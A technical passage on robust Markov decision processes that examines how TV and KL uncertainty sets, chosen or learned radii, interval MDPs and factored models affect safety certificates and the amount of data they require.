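The radii in the earlier experiments, from 0.3 to 0.6, are much too large for this purpose. With a radius of 0.3 in every step, a system that never fails under the nominal model has a robust safety probability of 0.343 after only three steps. Such radii can still produce policies that cope well with changes, but the resulting robust values give almost no information about safety.

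The low number is calculated correctly, because the uncertainty set contains a system that fails with probability 0.01 at every step and therefore survives 100 steps with probability 0.366. A single radius has to cover both ordinary errors and catastrophic ones. An error of 0.01 in the probability of a slightly better or worse next state has little effect, but an extra 0.01 chance of immediate failure at every step greatly reduces the probability of surviving 100 steps.

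Knowledge about which transitions are possible can make a large difference. Suppose a good machine can become worn but cannot fail outright, and a worn machine either fails or is good again after service. Nominally, a good machine stays good and service always works. We can keep the radius of 0.01 but admit only distributions that respect these rules. The worst-case model then needs two bad events in a row to cause a failure. Write v_k and w_k for the survival probabilities of a good and a worn machine with k steps left. The recursion is

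v_k = 0.99 v_{k−1} + 0.01 w_{k−1}

w_k = 0.99 v_{k−1},

starting from v_0 = w_0 = 1. After 100 steps, v_100 is about 0.990, compared with 0.366 for the full TV balls.

The restriction is a stronger assumption, and the certificate is wrong if a good machine can fail without warning. Some balls also no longer allow a transition to the fail state, so the simplified TV dual, which takes the lowest next value to be zero, does not apply. DRPVI uses that dual, so its guarantee does not cover the restricted set.

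### Failures that have zero nominal probability

KL balls have the opposite fault, because they never allow an outcome that the nominal factor excludes. The KL dual gives the same answer. Suppose every next state that the nominal factor can reach has value 1. The expectation of exp(−V/β) is then exp(−1/β), and the expression to maximise becomes

−β log exp(−1/β) − βρ = 1 − βρ.

It approaches its maximum of 1 as β goes to zero, for any ρ. The robust safety probability is therefore 1 for every radius and horizon if the system never fails under the nominal model. If the real system fails with probability 0.01 at each step, the certificate is still 1, but the real probability of staying safe over 100 steps is 0.366.

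The learning guarantees exclude this case by assumption. For KL sets, Blanchet and colleagues assume that the optimal β in the dual is bounded away from zero. The optimal β is zero for a system without nominal failures, so their theorem doesn't apply to the systems a safety engineer would most like to build.

A tiny nominal failure probability gives a very different result than a probability of zero does. The table assumes the same nominal failure probability in every working state, a horizon of 100 steps, and a radius of 0.01 for both distances. The same radius means different things for TV and KL, so values are best compared within a column.

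| Nominal failure probability per step | Nominal safety probability | Robust, KL radius 0.01 | Robust, TV radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.366 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.854 | 0.366 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.686 | 0.362 |
| 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.065 | 0.133 |

Raising the nominal failure probability from zero to one in a million barely affects the nominal safety probability, but it lowers the KL value from 1 to 0.854. The worst-case failure probability at each step is then about 0.0016, more than 1,500 times the nominal one.

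One remedy is to add a small probability of failure to every nominal factor before drawing the KL balls. The certificate then depends heavily on the amount added, as the difference between 0.854 and 0.686 shows. Data without failures can only give an upper limit on this amount. If 500 visits to a state-action pair produce no failure, the failure probability there is below about 0.006 with 95% confidence. An engineer who wants to add only one in a million therefore needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the physics.

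### Who chooses the radius

Most papers on feature-rectangular sets treat the radius ρ as an input. As recently as 2025, Gu and colleagues defined the set with a given uncertainty level ρ > 0, and Liu and Xu set the radius by hand in their experiments. Their theorems hold for any radius in the stated range and do not determine which one describes the real system.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the certificate is valid if the real rows are mixtures of factors within ρ of the nominal ones. The confidence level covers only the error from limited data, not the chance that the radius ρ is too small, so a "95% certificate" with a guessed radius can be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

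The radius ρ is needed because the planner expects the real system to differ from the one that produced the data. If the two are the same, ρ can be zero, the second inequality in the chain becomes an equality, and the penalised estimate is a certificate on its own. Otherwise, even unlimited data from the training environment cannot show how much the real system differs from it.

The choice of radius is easier to judge if the engineer first calculates the largest radius for which the certificate still meets a requirement. For a good machine running slowly over two shifts, the robust value is 0.992 − 2ρ + ρ² when ρ is small, so it stays at or above 0.9 for radii up to about 0.047. The engineer then has to judge whether light and heavy shifts in the real factory could differ from the nominal ones by more than that, which is a question about the machine rather than an abstract parameter.

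In work on verifying unknown systems, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses data from the true system to construct an uncertainty set that contains its transition model with probability at least 1 − δ. When the set contains the model, every policy's robust value is at most its true value, so this bound also holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The sets constructed this way link the rows of the transition matrix and are hard to optimize over exactly, so the paper replaces them with larger sets that are easier to handle. The bound remains valid because the minimum over a larger set is never higher.

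*Achieving the Asymptotically Minimax Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* also builds its set from statistically plausible models, although its aim is to learn a good policy. Such sets account for having limited data from a system that doesn't change. If the system might change after the data is collected, the modeler still has to decide how large a change to allow for.

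## Can the set itself be learned so that it contains the true system?

If the policy will run on the same system that produced the data, the planner can use the data to construct a set that contains the true transition model with a stated probability, instead of guessing a radius. The difficulty is keeping the set small enough for its lower bound on the policy's value to be useful.

### A radius computed from the record

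Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL*, construct such a set in feature-rectangular form. They consider discounted problems with N recorded transitions and estimate the factors by ridge regression on the features. Each factor then gets its own radius,

ρ_i = c₁ · √d/(1 − γ) · log(Nd/((1 − γ)δ)) · √((Λ⁻¹)_ii),

where γ is the discount factor, c₁ is a constant and Λ is the same regression matrix as in DRPVI. If the record determines a factor poorly, (Λ⁻¹)_ii is large and so is the ball.

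The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in expected value over all functions of the form max_a Σ_i φ_i(s,a) w_i, where the vector w has length at most 1/(1 − γ). Value functions in a linear model have this form, so this distance, unlike TV or KL, ignores errors that cannot affect a value. As a result, the radius does not depend on the number of states. Some value functions need a w up to √d times longer than the class allows, which makes the set more pessimistic for them but no less valid.

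With probability at least 1 − δ, every true factor lies in its ball, so the true model lies in the set. The proof requires non-negative features and transitions that are exactly linear in them, but it does not require any coverage. If the data contain no information about a factor, its ball is very large. Panaganti and colleagues do not give a value for c₁, which is the obstacle to using the set as a certificate.

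These radii are closely related to the pessimism penalty of offline algorithms. For a value function in the class, the worst expectation over ball i is at least the estimated expectation minus ρ_i. Averaging these lower bounds with the weights φ_i(s,a) of a state-action pair gives the pair's estimated expectation minus Σ_i φ_i(s,a) ρ_i. This sum is DRPVI's penalty with a different coefficient.

Coverage matters for how good the learned policy is. Panaganti and colleagues assume that the record covers each feature in proportion to how much the optimal policy uses it in the true system. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap to the optimal policy is then of order

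√(d·r/(C N))/(1 − γ)²,

where C measures the coverage and r, which is at most d, is the number of independent directions in feature space that the optimal policy uses. The robust algorithms described earlier need coverage under every model in the set, because the deployed system may be any of them. Here the true system is the only one that counts.

The experiments test only the version for small problems, which puts a ball around the transition row of every state-action pair. A pair with n visits gets the TV radius √(max{S, 2 log(2SA/δ)}/n), capped at 1. The test problem, with 16 states and four actions, is to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. When the data favoured the optimal actions, the robust method found the optimal policy with about 4,000 samples, while ordinary value iteration on the estimated model had not converged after 100,000. When the data covered all pairs equally,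 ordinary value iteration needed fewer samples.

A good policy takes far fewer samples to learn than a useful certificate. If the 4,000 samples were spread evenly, each state-action pair would have about 62 visits and a radius of about 0.5. Under the worst model, half of the probability could then go into a hole at every step, so the robust value would be close to zero.

### Projecting a confidence region onto single factors

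We can turn any confidence region for the factors into a feature-rectangular set. Suppose a statistical method produces a region C of factor matrices (μ_1, …, μ_d) that contains the true matrix with probability at least 1 − δ. Let B_i be the projection of C onto factor i, which is the set of values that μ_i takes among the members of C. The new uncertainty set contains every model whose factors are chosen independently from B_1, …, B_d.

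Whenever the true matrix lies in C, each true factor lies in its own B_i, so the new set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, without dividing δ among the factors. The factors vary independently, so the robust recursion can take a separate minimum for each factor.

The projection discards the constraints that C places on combinations of factors. Suppose that all the data on the machine that wears out come from a good machine running fast, which has weight ½ on light shifts and ½ on heavy ones. The data show that its failure probability is between 0.09 and 0.11. The failure probabilities of the two factors therefore add up to between 0.18 and 0.22, and either alone may be anywhere from 0 to 0.22. The projected set allows both to be 0.22 at once, so a good machine running fast may fail with probability 0.22, twice the upper bound the data give.

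A planner can avoid this particular loss by projecting C onto the row of each state-action pair instead. The worst failure probability is then 0.11 for the good machine running fast. For a worn machine running slowly, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132, compared with 0.22 under the projection onto factors. The recursion still works because the resulting set is per-pair, but it needs a minimisation for every pair rather than for every factor.

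The same loss explains why DRPVI's penalty is a sum over features. For a fixed next-value function, the usual confidence region for the regression errors e is the ellipsoid eᵀΛe ≤ β². The largest error it allows for a state-action pair with features φ is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Projecting the ellipsoid onto each factor i allows errors of up to β√((Λ⁻¹)_ii), and adding these with weights φ_i gives the sum in the penalty. In the earlier record of 200 visits that hardly separated light shifts from heavy ones, this sum was almost six times the largest error the ellipsoid allows.

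If the data contain separate samples from each factor, requiring a product set loses nothing, because independent confidence regions for the factors already form a product. To cover a system whose factors may each move by up to ρ in TV after the data are collected, we add to B_i every distribution within ρ of one of its members.

### What it costs to contain a whole factor

A system that never fails under the nominal model needs a TV radius of about 0.0001 to get a certificate of 0.99 over 100 steps, as calculated earlier. For a learned set, the radius must also cover the sampling error. Weissman's inequality, a standard bound from 2003, says that after N independent draws from a distribution over S outcomes, the observed frequencies are more than ρ from the truth in TV with probability at most

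(2^S − 2) e^(−2Nρ²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives N = log((2^S − 2)/δ)/(2ρ²). With 10 outcomes (S = 10), 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and ρ = 0.0001, the logarithm is 9.93 and N is about 5 × 10⁸. For the same values, the bound that Panaganti and colleagues use for their small-problem version, max{S, 2 log(2/δ)}/ρ², gives N = 10⁹.

Bounding only the factor's failure probability gives the same certificate with about 17,000 times fewer samples per factor. If that probability were 0.0001 or more, the chance of seeing no failure in N draws would be at most 0.9999^N, which falls to 5% at N = 29,956. So about 3 × 10⁴ draws without a failure are enough. If every factor's failure probability is at most 0.0001, the probability of staying safe for 100 steps is at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.990, whatever else the factors do.

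The TV ball needs many samples because it has to cover sampling error in ordinary outcomes as well as in failures. If a machine ends a shift in good condition half the time, the observed frequency after N draws is typically off by 0.5/√N, which falls to 0.0001 only after 25 million draws. The exact split between good and worn may hardly affect safety, but TV distance gives errors in that split the same weight as errors in the failure probability.

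| What the data must establish, with 95% confidence | 10 next states | 1,000 next states | 100,000 next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole distribution, within 0.0001 in TV | 5.0 × 10⁸ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹² |
| The mean of one fixed value function between 0 and 1, overestimated by at most 0.0001 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| A failure probability of at most 0.0001, with no failure observed | 3.0 × 10⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁴ |

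The second row is easy to confuse with the first. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a single average. Panaganti and colleagues report that a 2023 paper by Wang, Hu and colleagues applied the inequality to the distance between whole distributions, which made its bound look better by a factor of √S.

Bounding a factor's failure probability by 0.0001 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 draws without a failure, which is likely only if the true probability is much lower. The chance of such a run is 97% if the true probability is one in a million, but only 5% if it is 0.0001. A single observed failure raises the number of draws needed to about 47,000. With 20 factors and no failures, dividing the 5% error probability among the factors raises it to about 60,000 per factor. When the data come from mixtures and a pair with weight φ_i on factor i has failure probability at most p,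 we can conclude only that the factor fails with probability at most p/φ_i.

The bound also treats all working states alike, so it helps only if every factor is nearly safe. A heavy shift that fails with probability 0.2 makes the bound useless. A more informative set would bound each entry of a distribution separately, with a tight bound on failure and looser bounds on common outcomes.

### Intervals for single transitions

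Researchers who verify unknown systems already learn such sets for each transition. An interval MDP gives every transition probability a lower and an upper bound, and the next-state distribution of a state-action pair can be any distribution within those bounds. The worst case is easy to find by giving each next state its lower bound, then assigning the remaining probability to the lowest-valued states first, up to their upper bounds.

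Schnitzer and colleagues describe the standard way to learn the intervals. The number of times a transition occurs among the visits to its state-action pair is a binomial count, so a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a binomial probability, bounds the transition's true probability. Each interval is allowed an error probability of δ/(S²A), so all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. If a pair has no visits, the interval for every next state is [0, 1]. If the modeller knows that a transition is impossible, its interval is exactly zero, which is why the certificate was so much higher for the machine that cannot fail without warning.

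Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, see the division of δ as a practical limitation in large models. By itself, the division makes the required number of visits to a state-action pair grow only logarithmically with the number of transitions. A model with 9.6 million transitions and an overall confidence of 99.9% needs about 240,000 visits without a failure to bound one failure probability by 0.0001, compared with 30,000 for a single transition at 95%. The need for separate visits to every state-action pair adds more to the total number of samples.

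The upper bounds on the probabilities of rare next states also add up. If a state-action pair has 1,000 possible next states that never appear in the record, each with an upper bound of 0.0001, the worst model can assign them a total probability of 0.1. Merging all failures into one fail state avoids this for failure itself, but not for states from which failure is likely.

### Intervals on shared parameters

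Schnitzer and colleagues reduce both drawbacks by using known links between transitions. They start from a parametric MDP, in which each transition probability is a known expression in a few unknown parameters. In one example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable channels. At each position, the probability that a message gets through is v_1θ_1 + v_2θ_2, where the coefficients v_1 and v_2 are known and the reliabilities θ_1 and θ_2 are the same everywhere.

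Their method pools the counts of all transitions that have the same expression and computes one interval for each distinct expression. Every interval [l, u] then becomes a constraint on the parameters, such as l ≤ v_1θ_1 + v_2θ_2 ≤ u. The region of parameter values that satisfy all the constraints contains the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. For instance, if two transitions have probabilities θ and 1 − θ and both have the learned interval [0.4, 0.7], θ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas treating the intervals separately would allow both probabilities to be 0.7.

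Because the exact worst case over this region is hard to compute, Schnitzer and colleagues use one of three larger sets that allow the recursion:

- The pairwise set lets each state-action pair choose its own parameters from the region. It is the tightest of the three but requires a linear program for every pair in every round of the recursion.
- The expression-wise set computes the lowest and highest value of each distinct expression over the region. This takes two linear programs per expression, once, and the result is an ordinary interval MDP.
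- The parameter-wise set replaces the region with the smallest box around it, which takes two linear programs per parameter. It can be looser than the original intervals.

If we treat the entries of the factor matrix as the parameters, the set of parameter values is a special case of the region C above. Each transition probability Σ_i φ_i(s,a) μ_i(s') is linear in these entries, and requiring each factor to sum to one adds more linear constraints. The product of the projections onto factors contains the pairwise set and lies inside the parameter-wise set, because it keeps the links between entries of the same factor but drops those between factors.

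The table shows results for the two largest problems in which a policy's value is a probability. In the aircraft problem, the policy must steer one aircraft past another without a collision. In the rover problem, the rover must reach a target without losing contact for too long. Each set comes from the same 100,000 simulated runs at 99.9% confidence. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value that the set allows for the true system's optimal policy.

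| Set | Aircraft, 294,458 states | Run time (s) | Rover, 1,749,083 states | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled intervals only | 0.628–0.920 | 688 | 0–0.877 | 2,169 |
| Parameter-wise | 0.550–0.928 | 878 | 0.044–0.922 | 2,554 |
| Expression-wise | 0.754–0.850 | 883 | 0.599–0.635 | 2,306 |
| Pairwise | 0.769–0.838 | 4,464 | none within two hours | – |

In the rover problem, the intervals alone give a lower bound of zero, while the expression-wise set gives 0.599 and takes about 6% more computing time. Many positions probably received few or no visits, but they share reliabilities with other positions, so data from those positions help estimate theirs. The expression-wise set also matched the pairwise one in several smaller problems. It failed on a betting game with 185,209 distinct expressions, where the linear programs took more than two hours.

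These ranges do not measure certificates for learned policies, because a learner does not know which policy is optimal. In separate tests on problems with 99 to 5,139 states, Schnitzer and colleagues updated the policy and the set as data came in. The linked sets reached the same guarantee as separate intervals with up to ten times fewer runs. Some of the other published values need checking. For example, the main results for one navigation problem give a range of 58.8 to 59.1 for the pairwise set, but the extended results give 67.9 to 68.1.

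They also compare their regions with an ellipsoid around a least-squares estimate of the parameters. The ellipsoid is closer to what the learning papers use. In the rover problem with 191,868 states, the expression-wise range was 0.488–0.515 for their region and 0.476–0.525 for the ellipsoid. The pairwise version of the ellipsoid timed out on every problem.

### A test of the assumed structure

The parameter region can be empty. If the assumed expressions are correct, this happens with probability at most δ, so Schnitzer and colleagues interpret an empty region as evidence against the model. They then use the original intervals, which do not rely on those expressions.

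A feature model could use the same test to detect wrong weights. In the machine example, the two rows for a good machine determine the row for a worn machine running slowly, and they imply that the worn machine ends the shift in good condition with probability 0.62. If the true probability is 0.34, as in the earlier example of wrong weights, about 200 visits to each of the three pairs would usually be enough to make the region empty at 95% confidence. The data have to come from the system that will run and include the pairs whose weights are wrong. A nonempty region does not confirm the weights, because wide intervals fit almost any model.

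### Components that move independently

Schnitzer and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of structure. The state consists of several components, such as ten machines in a network, and each component moves independently of the others given the current state and action. If a machine's chance of failing depends on its own condition and that of two neighbours, there are eight cases per machine, so there are 80 failure probabilities to estimate. A model that ignores this structure has a transition matrix with 1,024 rows of 1,024 entries, before counting actions. Having fewer probabilities to estimate reduces the data needed, by orders of magnitude in some problems they report.

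Each of these distributions gets its own uncertainty set, and the system's next-state distribution is the product of the components' distributions. The set of all such products is generally not convex, but some combination of the individual sets' corners still gives the worst case. With the other components fixed, the expected next value is linear in one component's distribution, so moving that distribution to the adversary's best corner never raises the value. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, so the paper also considers larger sets that are easier to search.

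A simple way to get an interval for the probability of each joint outcome is to multiply the bounds for the individual machines. Suppose the first machine works at the next step with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the second with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The resulting intervals allow a distribution in which both machines work with probability 0.18, only the first with 0.14, only the second with 0.24 and neither with 0.44. The second machine then works with probability 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, which exceeds its upper bound of 0.3.

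McCormick envelopes exclude this distribution. They are linear inequalities that follow from the bounds on the two probabilities p and q. For example, (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) can't be negative, so pq is at least 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02. The number of inequalities grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes per component. The 2026 paper uses the same envelopes when transition probabilities are products of parameters. The value is still a lower bound with either relaxation.

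### How these sets scale

These sets have confidence level 1 − δ for any number of states, but the amount of data needed for a useful lower bound changes with the number of states.

| Set | What the data must determine | Effect of more states |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-rectangular, with radii from a regression | d factors, as far as they affect values | None on the radius, which grows with d |
| TV ball for each pair | Every row | Radius grows like √S, and every pair needs visits |
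| Interval for each transition | Every transition probability | Each interval widens slowly, and every pair needs visits |
| Intervals on shared parameters | A few parameters | Slight, through the number of distinct expressions |
| Independent components | One distribution per component and case | Errors add up over components |

Only the set of Panaganti and colleagues is feature-rectangular, and they neither specify its constant nor test it. Neither verification paper uses one. Three of the six parametric benchmarks have known modes and unknown mixing weights, so they are closer to the linear mixture sets described earlier. All six have at most six parameters, whereas a feature model with 20 factors and 1,000 states has about 20,000 unknown entries, so the linear programs over the joint region would be much larger.

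Intervals on the entries of each factor would avoid those programs if some state-action pairs put all their weight on a single factor. With 20 factors and 1,000 states, there are 20,000 intervals. For all of them to hold with 95% confidence, bounding each factor's failure probability by 0.0001 takes about 136,000 draws per factor without a failure, or 2.7 million in total. With 10 actions per state and no shared factors, the same bound for all 10,000 pairs takes about 2 billion draws. This reduction is valid only if the weights are right, and testing them requires data from many different pairs.
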